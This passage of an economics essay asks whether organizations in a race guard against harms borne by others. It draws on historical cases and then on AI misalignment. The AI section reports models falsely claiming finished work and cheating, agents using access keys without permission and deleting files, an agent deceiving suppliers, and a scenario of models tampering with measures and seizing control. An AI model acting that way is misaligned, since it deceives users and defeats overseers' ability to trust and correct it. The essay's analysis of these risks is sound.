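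The estimate is rough because the researchers had data on fines for only 148 of the 478 violations. It also covers only violations that reached the press. Share prices reflect investors' expectations about profits, so they don't measure managers' shame about a spill or fear of their neighbors. But Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original result and then repeated the study with newer data. The initial fall in share prices was smaller in the newer cases, and the average reputational penalty was still statistically insignificant.

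Even so, polluters don't necessarily pay for all the harm they do, since legal penalties can be much smaller than the damage. Companies also can't easily predict what they will owe. An earlier version of the research, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), could explain very little of the variation in legal penalties.

Companies that cheat their investors lose far more. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that American securities regulators had pursued for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the estimated reputational penalty was more than seven times as large. For every dollar that false accounts had added to a company's market value, the company lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. Of that extra loss,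 $0.36 came from expected legal penalties and $2.71 from damaged reputation.

These figures probably include some losses that have little to do with punishment. Karpoff, Lee and Martin attributed to reputation whatever loss remained after subtracting the inflated value and the legal costs. But a fraud investigation can lower a firm's value by distracting managers or leading investors to discover that the underlying business is weak. Regulators may also have pursued the worst frauds, which would make the average loss look larger than it is for fraud in general.

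Companies that commit fraud also differ in many ways from companies that pollute, which makes the two hard to compare. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided much of this problem by studying British companies penalized by the same financial authorities. On average, the companies' value fell by almost nine times the fine. Reputational losses appeared only when the misconduct had hurt people who dealt with the company, such as customers and investors, rather than third parties.

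This is probably because customers and investors can leave, while strangers have no business to withdraw. Lenders, for example, can demand higher interest from a company whose accounts they no longer trust. Customers do sometimes boycott a polluting factory on its neighbors' behalf, but judging by the share prices, investors don't usually expect these boycotts to be large enough to matter.

Airlines are a useful test because a crash kills their customers, and other potential customers hear about it. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that an airline's share price fell significantly after crashes that were its fault, but not after other crashes. Higher insurance costs explained only part of the fall, so investors seem to have expected the airline to lose passengers too.

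Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that a serious accident cost an airline's shareholders about 1% of the value of their shares, much less than the accident's total cost. They also found little sign that passengers avoided airlines after accidents before 1978, when the government still controlled fares and routes. Being able to leave gives customers some power over a company, but they may not use it.

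### Heavier cars

Customers can also endanger outsiders by paying for their own protection. In a collision, the occupants of the heavier vehicle are usually safer because the lighter one changes speed more sharply. A driver who buys a heavier vehicle gains some safety but makes the roads more dangerous for everyone else. Other drivers then have a reason to buy heavier vehicles too.

White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, used crash records to estimate how larger vehicles affect the safety of their occupants and of other people. Replacing a million cars with light trucks, such as sport utility vehicles and pickups, would kill between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists a year. For each fatal crash that occupants of the larger vehicles avoided, there were at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others.

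One objection is that people who buy trucks may drive differently from people who buy cars. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, used three methods to separate the effect of weight from other differences between crashes. For people in a vehicle of a given weight, being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 40 to 50%. They estimated that drivers imposed $136 billion a year in costs on one another this way, equivalent to a gasoline tax of 97 cents a gallon.

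Neither study shows how much vehicles grew because buyers wanted safety, since people also buy trucks to carry things. But the studies do show why better-informed customers would not always help outsiders. American crash ratings have mostly measured how well a vehicle protects the people inside it. When a buyer uses these ratings to choose a heavy vehicle, the buyer and the manufacturer are both responding to a concern for safety, but neither has any financial reason to consider the harm to people in the other car.

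### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

Outsiders have more influence when an accident at one company threatens the whole industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It released little radiation, but the accident ruined the reactor, brought its owner close to bankruptcy and turned much of the public against nuclear power. Other utilities realized that a second accident anywhere in the country might lead the government to close their plants. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to inspect one another.

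Suppose an accident at one plant would cost its owner $1 billion and each of 50 other utilities $200 million in lost business and new regulation. The others would lose $10 billion between them, ten times as much as the owner. None of them could do much about a badly run plant alone, but together they would have a strong reason to find it and press its managers to improve.

INPO sends teams, including engineers from other utilities, to each plant about every two years. They watch the staff at work, look for weaknesses and grade the plant. INPO does not publish the results but has announced the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run utility has to face colleagues whose plants he or she is putting at risk. A poor grade can also raise a plant's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer, which may have lessons for AI liability.

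Embarrassment was not always enough to make firms improve safety. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history of INPO, describes the organization's long and mostly unsuccessful effort to improve the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO could identify a dangerous plant, but its advice had much more influence when a regulator was willing to close the plant.

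It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the industry. Plants might have improved without it, because federal regulators tightened their own rules after Three Mile Island and a utility loses money whenever a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. There are also no similar American plants outside INPO to compare with its members.

The chemical industry offers a partial comparison. After a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies faced similar public anger. Their trade association created a code of conduct called Responsible Care and required members to adopt it, but at first the program had no outside inspections and little punishment for members who ignored the code. King and Lenox (2000) found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members' environmental performance improved more slowly than that of comparable companies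 outside the program. Because the companies shared a reputation, they had a reason to promise better behavior, but they could also benefit from the promise without changing much.

### What changes when the prize is very large?

Liability may have a much smaller effect on companies that are racing than it had in Texas and after *Bestfoods*, or no effect at all. In the accident model with a prize of $300 million, a developer spends nothing on safety if it bears half the harm and $13.9 million if it bears all of it. With a prize of $900 million, a million dollars of safety effectively costs the developer $5.5 million, and it spends nothing in either case.

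The timing of a penalty also matters more in a race. A chemical company that doesn't install a filter today expects to be in the same business when the cleanup bill arrives. A competitor in a race may expect the race to be over by then. If it has won, it can afford the penalty, and if it has lost, it may have no money left to pay it.

For the same reason, the behavior of financially weak companies probably does carry over. Akey and Appel found that the response to *Bestfoods* was strongest among parent companies that already had environmental liabilities or were close to financial distress. A company that will fail unless it wins a race is in a similar position even if it looks rich, because it has little to lose from a disaster if it would go bankrupt anyway. Raising its liability without requiring money in advance may do very little. A bond like the Texas ones would work better if it were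 large enough and somebody were willing to issue it.

The difference between partners and strangers should also persist, because it depends on who can withdraw something the company needs, and companies in a race still need customers, investors and skilled staff. But a large lead can weaken even these partners' influence. Customers who dislike the leader's safety record may have no comparable product to switch to, and investors who expect an enormous prize may tolerate a scandal that would ruin an ordinary company.

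INPO would be harder to copy in a technology race. American utilities in 1979 mostly had their own service areas and didn't compete for customers, so they lost little by letting one another's engineers into their control rooms. Companies in a race might give away the methods that put them ahead if they did the same. They could also benefit from an accident that slowed a rival down, unless it led the government to stop everyone. After Three Mile Island, the utilities had good reason to expect that another accident would lead the government to shut them all down. They also had a regulator that could close one plant while the others kept running.

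## Which cases break the pattern, and what else could explain it?

Several racers seem to break the pattern. The Soviet missile and space programs lost valuable people in 1960 and 1967 because they rushed. American bomb designers and molecular biologists made an effort to protect strangers, although it is harder to say whether they did so unprompted.

### Soviet programs that endangered their own people

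In October 1960 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted at the United Nations that his country was making strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine". *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) points out that this was untrue of missiles that could reach the United States. The new R-16 missile would help to make it true. Its designer, Mikhail Yangel, and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, hoped to fly it before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on November 7.

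Technicians at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan fueled the first R-16 on October 23. Everyone without a task should then have left, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel. Propellant was leaking at more than 140 drops a minute. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong membranes, the seals that keep propellant out of the engine lines, so the missile could stand fueled for two days at most. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the head of the launch site later said that his team had proposed draining the tanks and its superiors had refused. There was no procedure for draining them, and a drained missile could not have been used for another attempt because the propellants were corrosive.

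Workers therefore repaired a fully fueled missile. Nedelin, who took at least two calls from the Kremlin on October 24, sat in a chair 15 to 20 meters from the missile. He reportedly asked, "What's there to be afraid of? Am I not an officer?" About half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset a sequencing switch that had stayed in the wrong position after a test. Because the onboard batteries were already running, turning the switch opened a valve and started the second-stage engine. The engine's flame burst the full tanks beneath it. The explosion killed 92 people according to RussianSpaceWeb and 126 according to Siddiqi, including Nedelin and the chief designer of the missile's control system. Yangel survived because General Aleksandr Mrykin had invited him away for a cigarette.

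Nedelin was as exposed to the harm as anyone could be, yet he wasn't careful. The accident model partly explains this, because the precaution worked against the mission. Draining the tanks would have meant losing the missile and missing the anniversary launch. Investigators also blamed the managers' overconfidence. Nobody at the pad could overrule Nedelin, because he chaired the test commission and the officers who should have cleared the area were his subordinates.

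The investigators recommended testing the control system more, changing the order of launch preparations and improving safety measures. They also wanted the pad working again within 10 to 15 days and launches to resume in November. The next R-16 flew in February 1961. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the inquiry, reportedly said that "all guilty had been punished already". Newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the government kept to that story until 1989. Another missile accident killed people at Baikonur on the same date, October 24, in 1963, and Russia no longer launches from there on that day, according to The Space Review.

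Soyuz 1 was a more public failure. The Soviet Union had not flown a crew since March 1965, and NASA had flown ten crewed Gemini missions in the meantime. Brezhnev, by then the country's leader, and Dmitrii Ustinov, who oversaw the space program for the Communist Party, wanted a flight in time for May Day 1967. But all three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft had gone badly. The first spacecraft failed to orient itself for reentry and was lost, the second launch attempt ended in an explosion that wrecked the pad, and the third spacecraft sank in a lake with a hole in its heat shield.

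The engineers and suppliers share the blame with the politicians. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* reports that when the design bureau asked them whether to fly another uncrewed test, most recommended going straight to a crew. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head, objected that the improved heat shield needed more testing. Mrykin and a deputy chief of the launch site also objected to the launch, but majorities overruled all three.

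Vladimir Komarov took off on April 23 and died the next day. His main parachute jammed in its container, the reserve tangled with a smaller parachute that was still attached, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometers an hour. According to the second part of The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, even the three men who had objected had not suspected the parachute. The official inquiry concluded that cabin pressure had squeezed the container once its lid came off in the thin air. The third test flight did not reveal this fault because air had escaped through the hole in the heat shield. Soyuz 2, which was to follow a day later with three cosmonauts, probably had the same fault.

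Komarov's value to the program is clear without looking at its safety record. He was one of its few test pilots and the first cosmonaut to fly twice, and his death would be news around the world. The program risked his life anyway. After he died, it redesigned the parachute container and dismissed the chief designer of the parachutes. Soviet crewed flights did not resume until October 1968, the same month as NASA's.

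These accidents contradict the idea that racers protect their own people. They are weaker evidence on whether racers protect their own people better than they protect outsiders, because neither launch posed a separate danger to outsiders that the same managers had to weigh.

Mayak, the Soviet counterpart to Hanford, neglected both its workers and its neighbors. It began making plutonium in 1948, and in 1951 its workers received an average gamma dose of 0.3 sieverts, or about 30 rad, according to *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers*. Hanford's limit of a tenth of a roentgen a day would have allowed about 25 rad over 250 working days, so the average Mayak worker received more that year than any Hanford worker was allowed. People who breathed plutonium dust at Mayak had no respirators from 1949 to 1958. The plant also dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, and villagers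 downstream drank the water. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the workers' exposure to inadequate knowledge of the materials, but *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* notes that the plant had monitored its workers' doses from the start. The managers had less to fear from high readings than an American contractor did, because their workers could not freely leave the closed city where they lived and the state could send more. An organization loses little by harming workers it can compel or replace. Compulsion can't be the whole explanation, though, since doses fell sharply over the next decade, when the state still had its power over the workers but also had its bomb.

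### Keeping bombs from going off by accident

A nuclear bomb uses ordinary high explosive to squeeze a core of plutonium or uranium. Crews of early bombers kept the core apart from the explosive until they needed it, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States began to deploy weapons with the core sealed inside. Fire or impact could now scatter plutonium, and a stray current in the wrong circuit might set off the bomb. Most of those killed would have been people living nearby.

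In 1959, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the electrical systems of American nuclear weapons, studied the risk of nuclear accidents. They feared an accident partly because of "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). They also worried that someone might mistake one for the start of a war. Harm to outsiders was therefore already a political liability before the famous crashes of the 1960s.

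Sandia worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, which was then keeping quiet about iodine in milk. Both dangers threatened strangers, but the Commission could conceal contaminated milk and not a nuclear explosion in North Carolina. Such an explosion nearly happened in January 1961, when a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One of them went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell. A single switch in the "safe" position prevented the explosion, and switches of that type had failed in other incidents.

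By then Sandia was already fitting warheads with sensing devices that complete the firing circuit only after detecting the conditions of a real launch. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an insider's history, dates these changes to 1959–61. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces, after members of Congress had toured bases in Europe and found the arrangements worrying. The locks protected the public from an unauthorized explosion and also kept the weapons under the president's control.

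Publicity did not always favor safety. After a bomber crashed in Maryland in January 1964, an Air Force team prepared to haul two bombs away quickly with heavy equipment to limit press coverage. Sandia's representative objected that nobody knew the bombs' condition, and the team agreed to a slower recovery. When another bomber carrying nuclear weapons burned on an Indiana runway that December, Stevens recalled no particular concern among the laboratory's weapon developers.

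Two accidents abroad were much harder to ignore. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refueling plane above Palomares in Spain. The high explosive in two of its four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants. Another bomb lay in the sea until April. In January 1968 a B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland, and plutonium from its four bombs contaminated the area. The Air Force reduced its flights of armed bombers after Palomares and ended them after Thule. Fear of another accident was only one reason to stop, because the flights were also expensive and long-range missiles had made them less useful.

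In March 1968, less than two months after Thule, Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, set new safety limits for nuclear warheads. Until then, the usual requirement had allowed a one-in-a-million chance that a component failure would set off a warhead, with no period specified. Walske worried that someone might apply this to each of about 10,000 weapons and conclude that the country had accepted a one-in-100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. According to Stevens, nobody in authority could have accepted that figure politically. The new limits were one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident. Walske wrote that he did not expect them to add to the time or cost of developing weapons.

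Precautions with larger drawbacks were adopted less widely. Sandia set up a weapon safety department in 1968 with a planned technical staff of six. Its engineers helped design a bomb that would respond only to a distinctive series of electrical pulses. The old safety switches could be operated by a simple 28-volt current, which damaged wiring in a burning plane could supply by chance. The pulse-operated switch became an early model for later safety systems. The engineers also studied a bomb strong enough to keep its high explosive from going off in a crash, which would have protected people from plutonium. It would have been heavier and several inches wider, and Stevens thought the Air Force was unlikely to want it. By about 1990, roughly half of American nuclear weapons had the improved electrical safety system, but only a quarter contained high explosive that was hard to set off by accident.

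Sandia's managers could be defensive too. When Tom Brumleve, one of their engineers, argued that the laboratory assigned far too few people to safety compared with reliability, they recalled his report and kept a single copy on file. In 1974 a Sandia vice president told the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed safety improvements or retirement. Senior officials mostly delayed, reasoning that since no accidental nuclear explosion had occurred, they could do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. The Pentagon permanently stopped loading one suspect type of missile on alert bombers in 1990, after the laboratories' directors had testified in Congress and the *Washington Post* had exposed the problem (National Security Archive (2022)).

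The bomb designers protected strangers, but mostly from accidents that would also have threatened the weapons program. Protection came slowly when a safety measure made weapons worse or required expensive changes to older ones.

### The biologists who paused

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. This recombinant DNA might have carried genes from tumor viruses into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning such an experiment in 1971, but he postponed it after Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to object. No regulator had asked him to postpone it, and hardly anyone outside the field knew about the work.

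In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might spread antibiotic resistance or toxins, and experiments that used genes from animal viruses. They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and stood to gain a great deal from using it. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stronger containment for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous.

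The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best counterexample to the claim, since scientists in a competitive field delayed their work to prevent a harm that nobody had observed and that would have fallen largely on the public. But harming the public could also have hurt the scientists professionally. Most of them depended on public grants, and many feared that an accident, or even a public quarrel, would lead politicians to take over decisions about the research. Lawyers at the Asilomar conference warned them about lawsuits. The researchers and their students would also have been the first people exposed. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued binding rules for its grant holders, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the research at Harvard for several months.

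Those later events can't explain why Berg hesitated in 1971, and conscience seems to be a large part of the reason. Conscience was easier to act on because the pause lasted only about seven months for most of the work, applied to everyone, and left other experiments open. Cheating was also unattractive, because biologists had to publish a discovery to get credit for it, which would have revealed that they had broken the pause. A weapons program, by contrast, can use a secret result. The pause therefore reduced the contest effect for all the racers at once, which none of them could have done alone.

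### Six other explanations

Harm that is quick and visible may attract more care than harm that is slow and hidden, whoever suffers it. This explanation is hard to separate from the claim because harm to outsiders is often slow and hidden. Organizations watch their own people, so they tend to notice when those people fall ill. Slowness also helps keep harm from coming back to the organization, as it did with the iodine in milk. But an accident that kills a hundred neighbors in an afternoon brings reporters and lawyers, and the organization ends up bearing much of the harm.

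Managers may also ignore dangers that seem unlikely, but estimates of probability depend heavily on who makes them. Apollo carried a plutonium generator to the Moon, and NASA assumed that one launch in 1,000 would abort. Gene Blake, a Sandia engineer, suggested one in ten, based on his laboratory's experience with rockets. Stevens says Blake's argument led to the generator being protected against reentry. There was also a precedent. In 1964, the generator on a failed American satellite had burned up and spread plutonium through the atmosphere. Apollo 13's generator fell into the Pacific in 1970 without spreading plutonium through the atmosphere. In this case NASA did protect outsiders, with a measure that did not endanger its crews.

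Secrecy helps explain Hanford, Mayak and the quick return to launches after Nedelin's death. It cannot explain why the Apollo crew sat in pure oxygen, since NASA worked largely in public. Cost explains why the Air Force did not get a crash-proof bomb, but not why there was no fire team at the launch pad or radio warning about milk, which would have cost very little.

A past failure predicts the timing of safety spending better than the spender's share of the harm does. NASA's share of the harm from losing a crew was about the same in 1966 as in 1968, but by 1968 its managers had seen three men die. The same is true of Soyuz. In the 1970s, officials treated the absence of a nuclear accident as a reason to wait. Berg's letter is the clearest exception, because no one had yet fallen ill.

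Finally, care may depend on whether someone outside the project can say no. At Baikonur, the man in the greatest hurry also made the final decisions on safety. By contrast, around 1970 a safety review found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch a Polaris submarine missile by tampering with the shielding on its circuits. The Navy proposed changes, but Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission considered them inadequate and Walske agreed. The Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars (National Security Archive).

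### Comparing the cases

The table also includes the earlier American cases. The fourth column lists whoever could force the organization to take more care, and the last column gives the main precautions and delays the organization accepted.

| Case | Who bore the harm | How soon it showed | Who could insist on care | What the organization gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo fire, 1967 | Crew | Seconds | Congress | Little before; almost 20 months and $472 million after |
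| Lunar quarantine | Potentially everyone | No harm occurred | Health agencies, until NASA gained a veto | About $15 million, partly for research; no delay |
| Hanford iodine | Neighbors | Years to decades | Nobody outside the program | A few days of fuel cooling at first; about six months later on |
| Nevada fallout in milk | Milk drinkers | Years to decades | Almost nobody | Some measures near the site; no general milk warnings |
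| Nevada fallout on film | Film makers | Days to weeks | Kodak, by threatening to sue | Forecasts by telephone |
| R-16 explosion, 1960 | Launch workers and commanders | Seconds | Nobody at the site above Nedelin | Little before; about three months after |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Cosmonaut | One day | A commission that chose to fly | No further test flight before; 18 months after |
| Mayak | Workers and villagers | Weeks to decades | Nobody outside the state | Dose monitoring, but no respirators until after 1958 |
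| Accidental nuclear explosions | People near a crash | No such explosion occurred | Pentagon, president and Congress | Safety switches, a small department, slow replacement of old weapons |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Laboratory workers and possibly the public | No known harm | Nobody at first; funders from 1976 | About seven months for some experiments, then containment |

Many of these comparisons fit more than one explanation. For example, visibility and the share of harm borne both predict that film makers would get fallout warnings and milk drinkers would not.

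Hanford and Mayak are more useful because radiation harmed workers slowly at both plants. If slowness alone caused neglect, Hanford should have neglected its workers too, but it gave them radiation badges and enforced a daily exposure limit. The difference fits the idea that an organization protects workers it needs and can't force to stay, though the two countries also differed in wealth, experience and their position in the race. Heavier cars test the opposite case, in which the harm is quick and visible. A crash can kill people in the lighter car within seconds, yet buyers still choose heavier cars, so quick, visible harm isn't enough to make people careful when someone else suffers it.

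Nedelin and Soyuz 1 count against both explanations, since the harm was immediate and obvious and fell on the programs' own people. Haste, overconfidence and objectors' lack of power explain those accidents better. Asilomar counts against the view that people take care only after a disaster or when outsiders can veto their work. These comparisons support the claim about shares only as a tendency, which a strong enough race can override and which people sometimes resist out of conscience.

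Ten cases cannot support much more than that. The share of harm borne and the six other explanations make seven factors, and if each is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations. The cases are also not independent. The Atomic Energy Commission appears in several rows, and Mrykin was involved in both the R-16 and Soyuz 1. Apollo and Hanford helped to suggest the claim, so the fact that they fit it proves little. Knowing how things turned out also makes it hard to judge how likely a danger seemed at the time.

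The choice of cases probably distorts the pattern too. Disasters and famous acts of restraint are well documented, but an engineer who quietly delays a launch and prevents an accident may leave no record. Governments also hide failures that hurt their own people. A version of this table compiled in 1980 from official Soviet accounts would have left out the R-16 disaster, because in those accounts Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

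## Who is harmed when an AI system is misaligned?

The claim about shares leads to different predictions for different kinds of misalignment, because an AI developer bears far more of some harms than of others. Misalignment can first hurt the developer's customers, the developer itself, outsiders such as other companies, or everyone at once. A single fault can also hurt several of these groups in turn. For example, a model that tends to fake results might annoy a customer at first and later corrupt a safety test.

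### Customers

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes a researcher's experience with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts of the work and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially those a program could not easily check. When the researcher asked whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted it had not. On very hard tasks, the models often cheated without making this clear.

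A customer who discovers such a fault can switch to a rival's model, so the developer loses revenue soon after the harm occurs. But customers can only respond to faults they notice, and the researcher had the impression that models were improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself. Having a second copy of the model review the results helped, but the copy often missed cheating unless it was told to look for it. Runs that involved cheating also looked better while accomplishing less, so a customer who judges two models by how polished their reports are could end up paying for the worse one.

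This evidence comes mostly from one person's experience with unusually hard tasks and little supervision, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Redwood Research estimated about a 70% chance that these particular problems would greatly diminish within a year, but expected similar ones to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

### The developer itself

Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, so faults in those models harm them too. Models also sometimes use access keys without permission, delete files or cross security boundaries to finish a task. When this happens inside the company, the developer bears nearly all of the immediate harm and can usually trace it in its own records.

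In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) modeled how companies respond to losses of this kind. Each company in the model gives an AI agent computing capacity, and the agent diverts part of it to a task the owner did not authorize, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The owner gains nothing from the diverted capacity, so it has a reason to limit the diversion. Diversion across the economy also raises the chance of a loss that hits every company, but each company is too small to affect that chance noticeably, so it ignores its own contribution.

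Pinter asked four language models to suggest plausible numbers for 10,000 imaginary software companies. Under the models' central answers, agents diverted 1 to 7% of capacity, and the yearly chance of a shared loss was 0.1 to 1.3%. These figures are little more than informed guesses, and the chance was above 60% in some of the more pessimistic scenarios. But the difference in incentives doesn't depend on them. A company that stops its agent from diverting capacity keeps all the recovered work but gets only about one ten-thousandth of the benefit from the lower shared risk.

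If a frontier developer spends $10 billion a year on computing power for research and its misaligned agents waste 5% of it, the developer loses $500 million a year. It would gain from any fix that cost less.

If an AI doing research fakes a result about a faster training method, the next training run will probably disappoint, and the developer will lose time and computing power. But if it fakes a safety result, such as how well a monitor catches sabotage, nothing may go wrong until a model attempts sabotage, perhaps after the developer has sold it to thousands of companies. The developer has wasted money on the research, but other people may bear most of the eventual harm. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a similar problem, in which an AI is mostly helpful but tries so hard to score well that its safety work is too sloppy to reduce the danger.

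### Other companies and the public

Misaligned agents can also harm people who never dealt with the developer. Pinter's example is the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The victim of a break-in, like Kodak with its fogged film, is well placed to trace the harm and complain, so the developer may bear a substantial part of it.

Gradual harm is much harder to trace. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. The client believes that the AI has bad motives and that using such systems slowly takes power away from humanity. But hiring it saves $9,900, and one client's choice adds almost nothing to the problem. Many clients could reason this way, and none of them would have a complaint against the developer.

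Customers may even benefit from misalignment. Suppose an AI agent deceives suppliers to get its user a lower price, although its developer never intended it to lie. The user is satisfied, and the suppliers may never find out. As with heavier cars, the customer is then paying for a product that makes other people worse off. The developer has a commercial reason to fix the fault only if suppliers discover it or customers worry that the agent will deceive them too.

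The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also distinguished between the people most vulnerable to AI and the organizations responsible for preventing harm. For most risks, they assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Aviation and medicine have a similar gap between those who are vulnerable and those who are responsible, and both have become fairly safe, so the gap alone does not show that developers will be careless. More worryingly, the study concludes that the experts' estimates of catastrophic harm are consistent with competitive pressure on developers to take too few precautions.

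### Everyone

The last kind of harm is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down powerful AI systems that act against their interests. Redwood Research describes one way this could happen. Training that rewards apparent success could produce models that pursue it over longer and longer periods and tamper with whatever measures it. If the models became capable enough, the surest way to keep their scores high might be to take control from the people who score them.

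The table gives rough judgments for all four groups.

| First to be harmed | Share the developer bears | How soon the harm shows | Can anyone trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | High if they notice, low if they don't | Minutes to months | Usually, once someone checks the work |
| The developer | Nearly all, except for faulty safety research | Hours to months, but perhaps years for safety research | Usually, from its own records |
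| Outsiders | Varies with law and publicity | Days for a break-in, years for gradual harm | Often for a break-in, rarely for gradual harm |
| Everyone | Perhaps everything it has, but a tiny part of the total | Possibly too late to correct | Perhaps, but nobody may be left to sue |

### Would danger to themselves deter developers?

Some people think developers already have a strong reason to prevent a loss of control over AI, because they would die or be ruined along with everyone else. In aviation, for example, passengers would stay at home if flying were too dangerous to be worth it, so unsafe aircraft could not make the world much worse. By the same argument, the more dangerous an AI system is, the less anyone should want to build or use it.

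On this view, the main problem is ignorance. Nobody can reliably predict what AI will do over several decades, so developers may cause a disaster they would have avoided if they had seen it coming. A tax or a liability rule can influence a developer that knows about a danger and leaves others to bear it, but a developer that doesn't know about the danger needs better information.

AI Impacts argues the opposite. Most of the harm from human extinction would fall on other people, so someone can care a great deal about humanity and still take the risk for private gain. In one of its examples, a person must decide whether to deploy a model that has a 1% chance of being an existential threat. The person values humanity's future less than ten times as much as their own career, so to them the expected loss from deploying the model is less than a tenth of a career. Calling off the project would be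 a much larger loss.

Delay further reduces the harm that falls on the decision-makers themselves. AI Impacts expects that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that caused it. People commonly care less about strangers in the future than about benefits to themselves now, and a sixty-year-old executive might not expect to live to see it.

### What a trillion-dollar company can lose

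Both sides are partly right, because a loss can be large for the developer and still be a small share of the total harm. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused a catastrophe that cost the world one year's output, it could lose its entire value and still bear only 0.8% of the harm. In the accident model, a developer that bears this share and spends something on safety leaves 120 times as much risk as one that bears all the harm.

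The developer's share of the harm shrinks as the catastrophe grows, because once the company has lost everything, others bear the rest. If the damage reached ten years of output, the developer would bear less than 0.1% of it. The share is even smaller when counted in lives instead of money. If everyone died, a company's 8,000 employees would account for about one in a million of the deaths.

But even a small share can provide a large incentive. For the $1 trillion developer, a 1% chance of ruin is an expected loss of $10 billion, so removing that risk would be worth up to $10 billion to its owners and up to $1.2 trillion to the world as a whole.

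Suppose the developer expects to gain $50 billion in value from a new model if no catastrophe follows, and to lose $1 trillion if one does. It then gains on average from releasing the model as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 4.8%. If the model would bring the world $500 billion of benefits, including the developer's gain, the release is worthwhile for the world only if the chance is below 0.4%. Between those two figures, the developer's interest conflicts with everyone else's. Above 4.8%, the danger to itself is enough to deter the developer, as the optimists expect.

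The conflict depends on the benefits as well as the harms. If the release were worth $6 trillion to the world, or 120 times what it is worth to the developer, the two limits would be the same. People who doubt that AI companies are moving too fast can therefore point out that many of AI's benefits, such as earlier medical treatments, also go to outsiders. However, a developer that spends another six months on safety only delays those benefits. The comparison should therefore use what the world loses by waiting, which may be far less than what the technology is worth.

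### Disagreement about the danger

A developer's estimate of the probability of ruin can matter even more than its share of the harm. A developer that puts the probability at 20% expects to lose $200 billion, while one that puts it at 0.01% expects to lose only $100 million. The first figure is 2,000 times the second, whereas making the developer bear all the harm would multiply its expected loss by only 120. If developers badly underestimate the danger, better evidence could raise the loss they expect by more than liability would.

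Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because some leaders of AI companies have given high estimates of the risk and carried on. In October 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at 10 to 25%. *What if we just didn't build AGI* lists his statement with similar warnings from other companies' leaders. At a 20% chance of ruin, the developer in the example would need to expect a gain of $250 billion before a release was worth the risk to itself. A company that hopes to transform the world economy might expect that much.

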